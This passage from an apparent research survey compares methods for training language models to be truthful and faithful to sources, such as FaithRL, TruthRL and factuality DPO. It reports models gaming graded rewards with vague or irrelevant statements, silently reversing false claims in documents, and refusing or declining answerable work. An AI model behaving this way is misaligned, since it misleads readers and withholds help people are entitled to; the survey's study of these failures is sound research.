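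*FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters. The paper counts right answers, wrong answers (which it calls hallucinations) and needless refusals separately. Its models answered questions from MuSiQue, which require facts from several passages. Some questions come without a necessary passage, and the correct response to these is "I don't know". The table below shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on only the questions that the passages do answer. The last column is the percentage left after subtracting right and wrong answers.

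| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 19.7% | 49.1% |
| Imitation of examples that include refusals (CRaFT) | 19.8% | 7.2% | 73.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for right answers only | 65.9% | 23.5% | 10.6% |
| FaithRL | 54.2% | 9.1% | 36.7% |

CRaFT gave the fewest wrong answers, but it also reduced the model's right answers by more than a third. Ordinary reinforcement learning gave the most right answers and made wrong answers more common as well. Counting only one kind of answer would therefore hide these drawbacks. Gui and colleagues also prove, under simplified assumptions, that maximising right answers pushes a model towards never declining, while minimising wrong answers pushes it towards declining questions it could have answered.

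FaithRL tries to avoid both extremes by basing its rewards on the starting model's results. A right answer earns the share of questions that the starting model got wrong, a wrong answer costs the share that it got right, and declining an answerable question earns nothing. Before training, Qwen got 59.2 per cent of all the MuSiQue test questions right, including those it correctly declined, and 16.3 per cent wrong. With those figures, a model that has probability p of answering correctly can expect this reward if it answers:

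0.163 × p − 0.592 × (1 − p)

The result is positive only if p is above about 0.78. On a question it identifies as answerable, the model therefore does best by answering when its confidence is fairly high and declining otherwise. FaithRL also checks each reasoning step against the evidence. It gives no credit for unsupported steps in a response that did well, and it doesn't penalize supported steps in one that did badly.

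Some of the test questions come close to closed-book questions that the model can't answer. Gui and colleagues removed a necessary document from questions in HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, and kept only the questions that Qwen then failed in all 32 attempts. Neither the remaining documents nor the model's memory seemed to provide the answer. FaithRL training used only MuSiQue, but it raised the share of these HotpotQA questions that Qwen correctly declined from 79.2 to 92.4 per cent. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the share barely changed (92.6 to 92.7 per cent).

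The HotpotQA result suggests that a model that has learned to decline some questions can also decline new ones. But FaithRL rewarded declining directly, and the prompts still contained documents, so a model could decline after detecting that the answer was not in them. To decline a closed-book question, it would have to detect a gap in its own memory. A summariser trained with a consistency checker gets no practice at declining, because it can always leave out a doubtful detail and still write a summary.

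### Mathematics as a borderline case

Gui and colleagues also tested their models on two sets of mathematics problems, without further training. GSM8K contains school word problems, and MATH500 contains harder, competition-style ones. The problems come without a document, so they look like closed-book questions. The next table compares the results with those from reinforcement learning that rewarded only right answers.

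| Test | Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Right answers only | 72.3% | 26.5% | 1.2% |
| GSM8K | FaithRL | 86.9% | 12.2% | 0.9% |
| MATH500 | Right answers only | 46.6% | 47.2% | 6.2% |
| MATH500 | FaithRL | 53.6% | 44.8% | 1.6% |

The FaithRL model gave fewer wrong answers even though it declined less often, because it gave more right ones. Its reasoning also agreed more closely with the official solutions. Another model judged 74.1 per cent of its steps on GSM8K to be supported, compared with 67.5 per cent of the comparison model's.

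However, the experiment has no untrained model for comparison, so FaithRL may have improved the model's mathematics or only damaged it less than ordinary reinforcement learning did. Damage is plausible because the developers of the study's two starting models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, had reported GSM8K scores of about 85 and 92 per cent, though with different prompts.

Even a real improvement would be weak evidence that the model is more truthful when it answers from memory. A word problem about apples states how many apples there are, so the question serves as the source, and checking each step of the reasoning against it can correct a wrong answer. But if a model does not remember that *Frankenstein* was first published in 1818, it cannot work out the date from the question, however carefully it reasons.

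## Training that reduces false statements when no source is given

In most of the training described so far, the prompt contained the document that the consistency checker used. A developer can instead give the document only to the checker. For example, a model asked to write a short biography of Mary Shelley answers from memory, and the checker compares the answer with an encyclopedia article. If the model writes that *Frankenstein* came out in 1820, the checker lowers the score because the date in the article is 1818.

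The prompt contains no source to copy, so the model can get this reward only by stating what it remembers correctly and leaving out the rest. The checker used to keep summaries faithful to their source can therefore also make a model more truthful, even if the faithfulness learned from summarising never carries over to other tasks. The result still depends on the grader's document. If the grader uses an encyclopedia with a wrong date, the model is rewarded for giving that date.

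### Preferring the more accurate answer

The clearest early example comes from Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*. They had a Llama model with 7 billion parameters write ten short biographies of each of 355 well-known people, and six answers to each of six questions about 200 medical conditions. They turned these into training data as follows:

1. GPT-3.5 split each answer into single claims.
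2. A smaller model judged whether the Wikipedia article on the person or condition supported each claim.
3. The answer's score was the share of its claims that the article supported.
4. Within each pair of answers to the same prompt, the one with the higher score became the preferred answer for DPO.

Another version of the method uses no document. It turns each claim into a question, asks a model that question 20 times, and scores the claim by the share of answers that match the most common one. The next table gives the average number of correct and incorrect claims per answer for Llama-2, on people and medical conditions that the training left out.

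| Training | Biographies, correct | Biographies, incorrect | Medical, correct | Medical, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| DPO, scored against Wikipedia | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| DPO, scored by confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |

Training that scored claims against Wikipedia led the model to make fewer false claims and more true ones, so it had not simply learned to say less. Since the training contained nothing about the people in the test, the additional facts must already have been in the model. Training that scored claims by confidence reduced errors without adding correct claims, except that with the older Llama-1, errors on medical questions rose slightly.

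Tian and colleagues used the same checker for training and for measuring the results, so they also paid people to check answers from Llama-1. These raters judged 58 per cent of the claims in its biographies correct before the training on Wikipedia scores and 85 per cent afterwards. For medical answers, the figure rose from 66 to 84 per cent.

The gains were smaller for Llama-2-Chat, which its developers had already trained on human preferences. Its errors fell from 6.4 to 4.1 per biography but only from 5.5 to 5.3 per medical answer.

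### Better biographies, worse model

A developer can also give a source document to whoever writes the training examples, which should reduce mistakes in them. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried this with Llama-2 in *FLAME*. When the model could search, 55.4 per cent of the claims in its biographies were correct, against 39.1 per cent when it wrote from memory. They then trained the model on both kinds of biography and tested it without search.

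| Training | Claims correct | Correct claims per biography | Wrong claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Imitating biographies written from memory | 37.9% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Imitating biographies written with search | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, more accurate over less accurate, both from memory | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO, written with search over written from memory | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

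The model trained on the more accurate text was less accurate, and DPO made the effect much worse. Lin and colleagues think the biographies written with search contained facts that the model didn't know. For example, the writer had just read where a person was born, but the model in training saw only a name and a confident statement of the birthplace, so it could learn to state a birthplace whether or not it remembered one.

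Summarisers trained on XSum have the same problem, because the journalists' summary sentences often contain facts that the articles lack. The biographer is also trained on text that depends on information it doesn't have, but that information is missing from its memory rather than from an article.

Lin and colleagues' method, FLAME, first sorts instructions by whether they call for facts. For those that do, it trains a 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 on the model's own answers instead of human ones. It then trains the model with DPO on two sets of preference pairs, one for helpfulness and one for factual accuracy. The share of correct claims in the model's biographies was 47.9 per cent, compared with 42.3 per cent under the standard procedure, and its answers to general instructions were about as good.

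FLAME also scored higher than the standard procedure on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. Lin and colleagues scored the written answers with ROUGE and BLEU, another measure of shared wording, but the two often gave conflicting results. During DPO, the standard model's BLEU score fell from 0.37 to 0.03 while its ROUGE score rose from 0.20 to 0.54. FLAME's final scores were 0.20 on BLEU and 0.96 on ROUGE, so whether the whole procedure made the model more truthful than imitating human answers alone depends on the measure.

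### Guessing or forgetting

The idea that training on unfamiliar facts teaches a model to guess is older than FLAME. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using closed-book questions and Google's PaLM 2. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly in 170 attempts, then fine-tuned the model on datasets of the same size with different shares of unknown facts.

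The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it learned them, its accuracy on other questions fell, in a pattern that this formula fits well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned so far, and U is the same share for unknown facts. Accuracy is in per cent. A model that has learned a set of only known facts should score about 44 per cent, compared with about 29 per cent for one that has learned a set of only unknown facts.

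Most of the harm came late in training. When Gekhman and colleagues stopped early, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and including them made almost no difference. When they trained the model on only unknown facts until it had learned them, it correctly answered just 55.8 per cent of the questions on which it had previously been fully reliable.

A habit of guessing doesn't obviously explain those wrong answers. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* that new facts interfere with similar old ones. They taught models that invented places were in real countries. Some places had plausible names, such as Bergadena, and others had random codes for names. Accuracy on real places had dropped by 39 percentage points from its peak after a million plausible names, but by at most 4 points after a million codes. Both sets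 trained the model to assert things it hadn't known, so if a general habit of guessing were the cause, both should have done similar damage.

The researchers penalised the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of an earlier version. In a separate experiment with real facts, the penalty cut the loss from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned the new facts almost as well as without it.

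However, Kaplan and colleagues count only errors on questions that the model had previously answered correctly, so their test can't detect whether the model guesses more often when it never knew the answer. The worst result in *FLAME* looks more like guessing, because the model lost fewer than two correct claims per biography and gained 13 wrong ones. Forgetting alone would not produce so many additional claims. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) also reviews earlier evidence that models answer unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers attached to unfamiliar training examples. Forgetting and guessing probably each explain some of the errors.

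The argument for transfer is stronger if models learn to guess than if interference damages particular memories. Interference has little to do with how a model uses evidence, whereas a learned readiness to guess would be a general habit of answering without support. If training can strengthen that habit, other training might weaken it.

Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, looked for the same harm in ordinary training data. They took accurate answers written by people, estimated how uncertain the model was about each claim, and removed the most uncertain quarter. The estimate measures how much of the probability of the words the model might have written instead goes to words that keep the claim's meaning.

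When Llama-3.1-8B was trained on one full set of human answers, 50.2 per cent of the claims in its biographies were correct. Removing the unfamiliar claims from the training answers raised this to 70.5 per cent. The larger Qwen2.5-14B improved less, from 49.6 to 54.4 per cent, perhaps because fewer of the claims were new to it. Wu and colleagues trained for only three passes through the data, so stopping early may not be enough to avoid the harm from unfamiliar claims.

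The filter also removed useful content. GPT-4o was told to ignore whether the claims were true, and it rated both models' biographies as less informative in this comparison, though Qwen's became more informative in some others. Wu and colleagues propose instead keeping all the claims and training the model to list the doubtful ones after its answer.

### Filtering by the model's own beliefs

If unfamiliar claims cause the harm, a developer might get better results by selecting claims that the model rates as true, even when some of them are false. Newman and colleagues (2025) compared this method with filtering claims against documents in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*. They used three models of about 7 billion parameters each and three kinds of text: biographies, plots of books and films, and explanations of medical terms.

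For each subject they had a Wikipedia text and ten texts that the model wrote from memory. They split the model's texts into single claims and filtered them in one of two ways:

- The external filter kept a claim if MiniCheck, an entailment checker, found that the Wikipedia text supported it.
- The internal filter used a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity as it processes a claim and predicts whether the claim is true.

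Another language model then combined the remaining claims into new training texts. If no claims remained, the training text became a refusal, such as "I'm sorry, I don't know much about [subject]." Shorter texts tend to contain a smaller share of errors, so Newman and colleagues kept the same number of claims for each subject under every method. They also included a control that chose claims at random.

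The next table gives the percentage of claims that MiniCheck found supported when the trained models wrote about new subjects from memory.

| Subject | Model | No training | Wikipedia text | Own text, random claims | Own text, external filter | Own text, internal filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Mistral | 29.6 | 54.9 | 53.4 | 69.5 | 76.6 |
| Biographies | Gemma | 25.5 | 36.2 | 43.3 | 57.8 | 62.1 |
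| Biographies | Llama-2 | 31.6 | 32.9 | 42.2 | 60.5 | 65.9 |
| Plots | Mistral | 13.6 | 34.4 | 52.1 | 67.5 | 70.9 |
| Plots | Gemma | 28.7 | 21.4 | 34.5 | 50.9 | 52.3 |
| Plots | Llama-2 | 47.4 | 25.8 | 50.5 | 59.1 | 59.2 |
| Medical terms | Mistral | 34.6 | 56.8 | 41.1 | 60.9 | 68.8 |
| Medical terms | Gemma | 43.6 | 44.1 | 47.9 | 54.6 | 60.7 |
| Medical terms | Llama-2 | 33.2 | 48.9 | 41.2 | 57.9 | 65.1 |

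The Wikipedia text was the most accurate training material but gave some of the worst results. On plots, training on it made Gemma and Llama-2 less accurate. The internal filter came first in all nine rows, even though its training texts were less accurate than the external filter's. Its lead over the external filter ranged from almost nothing to 8 points. MiniCheck served as both the external filter and the final judge, which should have favoured the external filter.

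Newman and colleagues found that claims that passed only the external filter tended to be longer and more detailed than claims that passed only the internal one. The internal filter's advantage was generally largest for subjects that rarely appear in a large collection of web text. Both findings fit the explanation that models do worse after being trained to make claims they can't support from memory.

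Much of the improvement came from writing less. Training on random claims alone raised Mistral's score on biographies by 24 points, about half the gain from the internal filter. With that filter, the average biography shrank from 63 claims to fewer than 11, and Mistral refused 29 per cent of requests, up from 1 per cent. Multiplying the number of claims by the share that were correct suggests that the number of correct claims in a typical biography fell from about 19 to about 8. Tian and colleagues' method, by contrast, had increased the number of correct claims.

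The internal filter also depends on documents. Newman and colleagues trained each probe used for filtering on a separate group of 150 to 250 subjects. The labels were verdicts from MiniCheck, an entailment checker that checks claims against documents, and the probes learned from them which internal patterns go with true claims.

They also tested two of the models on subjects excluded from training. Each figure below is again the percentage of supported claims after training with the internal filter on one kind of text.

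| Tested on | Model | No training | Trained on biographies | Trained on plots | Trained on medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Mistral | 29.6 | 76.6 | 68.6 | 56.8 |
| Biographies | Llama-2 | 31.6 | 65.9 | 55.2 | 49.2 |
| Plots | Mistral | 13.6 | 59.7 | 70.9 | 54.1 |
| Plots | Llama-2 | 47.4 | 53.2 | 59.2 | 46.4 |
| Medical terms | Mistral | 34.6 | 53.6 | 52.0 | 68.8 |
| Medical terms | Llama-2 | 33.2 | 49.2 | 45.2 | 65.1 |

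Accuracy improved in 11 of the 12 cases where the training and the test used different subjects. The exception was Llama-2, which did slightly worse on plots after training on medical terms. Training on what a model knows about films can make its biographies more accurate, which suggests that it learns more than particular facts. But answers also became much shorter in most of these tests, and the comparison across subjects had no random control, so it's unclear how much of the transfer reflects better judgment about what to leave out. None of these tasks provided a source, so the results don't show that training with documents would have the same effect.

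### A reward only for answers without errors

The methods above build a training set once, usually from the untrained model's answers. Reinforcement learning can keep checking new answers as the model changes. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a binary retrieval-augmented reward, or Binary RAR. An answer earns 1 if a checker finds nothing in it that contradicts web pages retrieved for the prompt, and 0 otherwise.

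This rule is more lenient than the rule for summaries, because it penalises an added fact only if a retrieved page contradicts it. An answer that admits ignorance also earns the full reward, because it contradicts nothing.

Chen and colleagues applied the method to Qwen3-8B, using prompts from real chatbot conversations. The share of false claims in biographies and other long answers fell from 61.9 to 37.5 per cent, and the share of wrong answers on short questions fell from 60.6 to 27.6 per cent.

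After training, the average biography contained 13.6 claims, down from 30.0. Almost all of the lost claims were false, since the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

On PopQA, a set of short questions about people, places and works, the paper's figures imply that right answers fell from about 20 to 18 per cent of the total and wrong ones from 71 to 27 per cent. After training, the model declined the other 55 per cent. When it was required to guess, it got 20.6 per cent right, compared with 20.2 before training. It hadn't learned new facts or lost old ones, but it had become much better at declining questions it would have got wrong, as one would expect if it had learned to withhold statements it can't support.

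### How models exploit graded rewards

Binary RAR is an all-or-nothing reward, so an answer with one mistake scores the same as an answer with twenty. When Chen and colleagues instead rewarded the percentage of claims that documents supported, the model raised its score by adding true statements that had little to do with the question and by replacing specific details with general remarks that could hardly be wrong. The share of false claims in long answers fell to 40.6 per cent, nearly as low as with Binary RAR. But on AlpacaEval, where another model judges the quality of answers, the score dropped from 54.7 to 42.2, whereas with Binary RAR it was 53.9.

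Other graded rewards had similar weaknesses. Rewarding the share of claims that no document contradicted also made the model's statements less relevant. Rewarding a high factuality rating, on a scale from 0 to 10, led the model to exploit the rater's preference for certain styles. A reward for general quality, with no check against documents, slightly increased the share of false claims in long answers.

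The conference version of *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (ICML 2026) gives a theoretical reason why the binary reward does less damage. If training with a penalty for drift reached its ideal result, the probability of each answer would be proportional to

P_start(answer) × e^(reward / β)

P_start is the probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Every answer without a detected error gets a reward of 1, so training multiplies the probabilities of all these answers by the same factor. The ratio between the probabilities of a detailed correct answer and a vague correct one therefore stays the same. With a graded reward, the vague answer can become more likely relative to the detailed one if the detailed one contains even one doubtful claim.

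The conference page's conclusion that models can't cheat by giving vaguer or shorter answers is too strong. In Chen and colleagues' own experiments, the model learned to write very short, uninformative answers when the penalty for drift was weak. Roit and colleagues had the same problem with their smallest summariser.

### Rewards for declining

If a developer already has the right answers, the grader doesn't need a document. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) rewards a right answer with 1, a wrong one with −1 and "I don't know" with 0. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected reward for answering is p − (1 − p), which is higher than the reward for "I don't know" only when p is above one half. Under FaithRL's rule, with the figures for Qwen, that threshold was about 0.78.

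A simpler reward gives −1 to anything except a correct answer. Declining then scores the same as a wrong answer, so the model loses nothing by guessing. The table compares the two rewards for Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents in the prompt. Questions that the model answered neither correctly nor incorrectly appear as declined.

| Documents in the prompt | Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
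|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| No | Right answers only | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0.0% |
| No | TruthRL | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |
| Yes | None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Yes | Right answers only | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Yes | TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

When no documents were supplied, TruthRL removed nearly two thirds of the wrong answers and very few of the right ones. The loss was larger for Qwen2.5-7B, whose right answers fell from 30.6 to 24.9 per cent. Rewarding only right answers eliminated refusals to answer and increased the number of wrong answers.

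### Effects on faithfulness to a supplied source

If faithfulness and truthfulness depend on the same habit, training for truthfulness should also make summaries more faithful, but none of these studies reports a test of this. Chen and colleagues explicitly limit their work to false statements made from memory, and their tests of other abilities cover mathematics, programming, general knowledge and following instructions.

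Wei and colleagues' results with retrieved documents come closest to testing faithfulness to a source. TruthRL training produced more right answers and fewer wrong ones when the prompt contained documents, so the model may have used the documents better. But the researchers scored whether the answers were correct, and a model can give a correct answer from memory that the documents don't support. If a retrieved page dated *Frankenstein* to 1820, a model that ignored the page and answered 1818 would score higher than one that repeated the page's date.

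Training for truthfulness would probably improve some summaries, since a model that leaves out doubtful claims should invent fewer details. It would have less effect on true additions, such as Kevin O'Malley's job as ambassador, because neither Binary RAR nor TruthRL penalises them. Researchers could test this by having a model summarise the same articles before and after training with Binary RAR, and recording whether each unsupported addition is true.

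## When the source itself is false

An error in a document separates a model that follows its source from one that aims at truth, which accurate documents seldom do.

### Four ways to summarise an error

The Ostley item dates *Frankenstein* to 1820. A model that has learned the correct date, 1818, can repeat the error, attribute it to the item, flag it, or correct it without comment.

| Response | How the summary ends | Faithful? | Accurate and truthful? | Honest? |
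|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | "a novel of 1820" | Yes | Only as a report of the item | Only as a report of the item |
| Attribute | "a novel that the news item dates to 1820" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flag | "a novel of 1820. (Note: it came out in 1818.)" | The summary is, the note isn't | Yes | Yes |
| Correct silently | "a novel of 1818" | No | Only as a claim about the novel | Only as a claim about the novel |

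Attributing the date to the item keeps every property, but a reader may still come away with the wrong date. Flagging the error gives the reader the most information, but a consistency checker would probably reject the note because the item contradicts it. Training against a checker therefore discourages the most useful response.

The model could also leave out the date, which hardly matters to a story about a library. It doesn't have that option when the false claim is the main point of the document.

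### Pairs of documents with opposite claims

Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, tested this harder case with 940 pairs of documents. Both documents in a pair use the same template, on average 264 words long, which presents a claim as the conclusion of a large study by several institutions. One version contains a claim that models accept, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun. The other contains a conflicting claim, such as that the Sun orbits the Earth. The pairs cover three kinds of claim:

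- 386 pairs concern unsafe or offensive claims, such as dangerous advice on how babies should sleep, or stereotypes about ethnic groups.
- 248 pairs concern plain errors of fact or mathematics.
- 306 pairs concern contested questions, such as whether the multiverse is a scientific hypothesis, on which a model should have no firm belief.

The researchers asked 22 model checkpoints (saved versions of a model) to summarise each document in one sentence. Another language model, Qwen-2.5 32B, compared each summary with its document. It counted as faithful any summary that reported the claim unchanged, with or without a separate, open disclaimer. The main measure is the gap in the share of faithful summaries between the accepted claims and the conflicting ones.

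Every checkpoint had a gap. When the prompt directly requested a summary, the gap ranged from 3.8 percentage points for a small version of the open model Tulu 3 to 32.3 points for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each checkpoint reported at least 94 per cent of the accepted claims faithfully, so all of them could do the task. The gap was close to zero on contested questions, as expected if it comes from a conflict with the model's beliefs.

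Larger models often did worse. For Llama 3.1, the gap was 7.2 points with 8 billion parameters and 26.1 with 70 billion. On plain errors alone, the gap rose from 12.5 to 29.9 points. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that larger models hold firmer beliefs and detect conflicts more reliably.

In some failures, the summary reversed the document's claim without any warning. One document claimed that nuclear radiation always causes immediate death at any dose. GPT-4o was prompted to report only what the document stated, but its summary described a study that had found "consistent evidence refuting" this claim.

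The summary's implication about radiation is correct, but the summary misdescribes the study and so misleads readers about the evidence. Silently correcting a source in this way therefore sacrifices some truth as well as faithfulness.

### What post-training did to faithfulness

The researchers could compare checkpoints from successive stages of training for two model families, Tulu 3 and OLMo 3. The developers first trained the models to imitate good answers, then used DPO, and finally used reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The next table shows the gap in percentage points after each stage, in that order.

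| Model | All pairs | Unsafe or offensive claims | Plain errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8B | 6.3 → 26.1 → 23.2 | 10.8 → 52.4 → 47.9 | 6.1 → 21.0 → 15.7 |
| Tulu 3, 70B | 4.2 → 31.2 → 31.4 | 7.5 → 63.4 → 64.8 | 5.7 → 21.0 → 19.4 |
| OLMo 3, 7B | 5.0 → 11.3 → 11.6 | 5.9 → 17.6 → 18.4 | 9.7 → 13.7 → 15.3 |
| OLMo 3, 32B | 12.3 → 24.7 → 21.0 | 16.8 → 44.3 → 37.0 | 17.8 → 26.2 → 23.8 |

The gap grew most during DPO in every case, and the failures became harder to notice. Before DPO, the larger Tulu model reversed 6.2 per cent of the unsafe or offensive claims without warning. Afterwards it reversed 46.9 per cent, while the share it merely softened rose from 2.3 to 4.9 per cent.

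This was general post-training, meant to make the models more helpful and less harmful. It made them less faithful to documents they disagreed with, but they remained almost perfectly faithful to the others. A benchmark that uses only accurate documents would not have shown the change.

Training can also have the opposite effect. Zahraei and colleagues repeated the DPO stage for the smaller Tulu model with 1,119 pairs in which the preferred answer was a faithful summary of a document with a conflicting claim. This reduced the gap from 21.6 to 10.7 points. Developers can therefore train a model either to report a false claim or to override it, and a single disposition to be faithful and truthful would not explain both results.

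The experiments do not show whether the models' truthfulness changed. The researchers did not test the retrained model's safety or general ability, and they did not ask any of the checkpoints the same questions without a document. The models may have become more truthful when answering from memory as they became less faithful to false documents, but checking this would require a separate test.

### Was safety training the cause?

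Zahraei and colleagues propose that DPO penalised faithful summaries of harmful documents because the people or models choosing the preferred answers rated such summaries as harmful. In their account, the model then learned to avoid faithful summaries of other claims it treated as false.

To test the role of safety training, they trained Llama-3.1-8B twice on the published Tulu 3 data, once with all the data and once with repeats of other examples in place of those a classifier had marked as safety-related. In the results table, the safety score is an average over several safety tests, and the other columns give gaps in percentage points.

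| Stage | Data | Safety score | All pairs | Unsafe or offensive claims | Plain errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | All | 88.2 | 9.7 | 17.1 | 10.0 |
| Imitation | No safety examples | 49.6 | 8.7 | 14.9 | 10.3 |
| DPO | All | 80.1 | 21.8 | 40.4 | 20.8 |
| DPO | No safety examples | 48.4 | 20.2 | 32.9 | 25.0 |

The large fall in the safety score suggests that the filter removed most of the relevant examples. Yet the gap on unsafe or offensive claims after DPO fell by only 7.5 points, less than a fifth, and the gap on plain errors grew. DPO also widened the overall gap by 11.5 points without the safety examples, compared with 12.1 points with them. Most of the gap in this experiment therefore had some cause other than safety training, although the paper calls safety training "a primary driver" of unfaithfulness on unsafe content.

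A preference for correct statements is one possible explanation. The researchers gave the reward model from the Tulu 3 project pairs of answers written from fixed templates, one faithful to a false document and one not. It preferred the faithful answer in 78.6 per cent of pairs on unsafe or offensive claims, 97.4 per cent on contested claims, and only 23.1 per cent on well-known factual errors, such as the Sun orbiting the Earth.

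That would make sense if people generally prefer true answers and preference data trains models to favour them even when the task is to report a document. But the reward model usually preferred the faithful answer when the error was mathematical, perhaps because it failed to detect the mistake. On summaries that models had actually written, the reward model showed no significant preference when the content was unsafe.

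They also acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of DPO from that of the preferences used. Training on the same preferences with another method might have widened the gap just as much.

### How far the gap measures deception

A single average combines very different behaviours. Claude Sonnet had the largest gap, but it reversed only 1.3 per cent of the unsafe or offensive claims without warning. It refused to summarise 46.6 per cent of the documents containing such claims, which is unhelpful but doesn't mislead anyone. On plain errors, 23.4 per cent of its summaries reported the claim and then corrected it, which accounts for most of its 32.7-point gap there.

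Under the scoring rules, such a correction is unfaithful if it follows the claim in a sentence beginning "However", but faithful if it is a separate disclaimer. In both cases the reader learns what the document claims and that the model disagrees. If the rules had counted both as faithful, Claude's gap on plain errors would have been much smaller.

The documents were also invented, and some models detected this. One summary described a "purportedly large-scale" collaboration and noted that the document gave no specific data. When Claude had to reason before summarising, it often treated documents as parodies or fabrications, and it faithfully reported only 42.4 per cent even of the accepted claims. The judge counted these responses as failures, although the suspicion was justified.

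The judge seems reasonably reliable. Its classification of 100 summaries as faithful or unfaithful matched the majority verdict of five human annotators every time, though all the summaries came from one model. Each model wrote only one summary of each document under each prompt, so the figures don't measure how often its answer would change on another attempt. These weaknesses make the exact sizes of the gaps uncertain, but they don't explain the silent reversals in the Tulu models, which are unfaithful by any definition.

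### Attribution as a way out

Attribution seems to remove the conflict between faithfulness and truth, because a summary that begins "According to the source" can be true even when the source is wrong.

An explicit instruction can have a similar effect. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) has models turn structured data into sentences. One version of the prompt says that some inputs contradict common knowledge and that the model should treat them all as authoritative. A model that then writes a false sentence isn't deceiving the person who gave the instruction, but the sentence could still mislead someone who later reads it without the instruction.

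Zahraei and colleagues accept only part of this solution. Their scoring rules count "according to the document" as hedging, and so as unfaithful, if the document presents its claim as a confirmed finding. They reason that the phrase makes the claim sound weaker than it does in the document. Rashkin and colleagues, by contrast, based their test for attribution on that phrase.

The choice matters for real documents. The researchers also had seven models summarise 328 Reddit posts containing health misinformation, and found 37 to 46 per cent of the summaries unfaithful under the direct prompt. Silent reversals almost disappeared, and the most common fault was hedging. For a post by an anonymous user, "the author claims" is arguably the most accurate wording, so these rates probably overstate the problem.

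An open disclaimer satisfies the scoring rules and tells the reader more than attribution does, but a strict instruction to be faithful can stop a model from adding one. When summarizing offensive claims about social groups, Gemma 3 12B often reported the claim and added a disclaimer. When the researchers told it to add no knowledge, opinion or judgment of its own, the disclaimers disappeared and its share of faithful summaries fell from 86.9 to 60.6 per cent. For most of the 15 models tested, though, the same instruction made summaries more faithful.

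Readers also have to notice the disclaimer. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) finds that when models correct a user's false statement, they often obscure the correction by mixing agreement with disagreement. A useful training reward would therefore check that the summary matches the document, that the disclaimer is factually accurate, and that a reader could tell the two apart. The consistency checkers used to train summarisers check only the first.

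### Could faithfulness training make models more credulous?

A credulous model accepts a false statement because a document contains it. Repeating the statement in a summary does not prove that the model accepts it. If a model writes "a novel of 1820" when summarizing the Ostley item but answers 1818 when asked about the novel itself, it has reported the error without accepting it. Training on summaries could weaken this distinction, so that the model would also answer 1820.

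*To Trust or Not to Trust?* (2024) provides a suitable measure, which it calls situated faithfulness. It gives a model questions with documents that contain either the right answer or a wrong one, and averages the model's accuracy in the two cases:

score = (accuracy with true documents + accuracy with false documents) / 2

Suppose a model can answer 60 per cent of the questions from memory. If it always follows the document, it scores 100 per cent with true documents and 0 with false ones, an average of 50. If it ignores the documents, it averages 60. The best possible average is 80, which requires the model to follow every true document and reject every false one when it knows the answer. Training that made a model more credulous would lower its accuracy with false documents and might raise it with true ones, so researchers should report both figures as well as the average.

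A direct test would take these measurements before and after training on faithful summaries. The closest evidence comes from older summarisers. Song, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Entity-level Factual Adaptiveness of Fine-tuning based Abstractive Summarization Models*, replaced names in news articles, for example changing Daniel Radcliffe to Rupert Grint. They chose names that the model seemed to know already. They then compared the probability a model gave to the original name when summarising the original article with the probability it gave to the new name when summarising the altered one. A difference of zero would mean that the model followed the altered article as readily as the original.

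On one set of altered XSum articles, the difference for the summariser PEGASUS was 0.734 after ordinary training and 0.727 after Cao and Wang's contrastive training, which had made summaries of the original articles slightly more consistent. Filtering the training data reduced the difference to 0.681. Only training on altered articles reduced it substantially, to 0.132, and summaries of the original articles were then about as consistent as after contrastive training.

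Becoming more faithful to accurate articles therefore did not make these models much more likely to follow false ones. That risk probably depends on whether the training includes false documents, as Context-DPO's did. But Song and colleagues measured only what the models wrote in summaries, and the models were too limited to answer separate questions about the world.

To test whether a chatbot believes a false source, the question has to be clearly about the world. *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation* (2025) examines general training to follow instructions, not training for faithfulness. One of its prompts supplies a false document and asks for the correct answer "based on the document". A model that chooses the false option may believe it, or may just be doing what the prompt asked.

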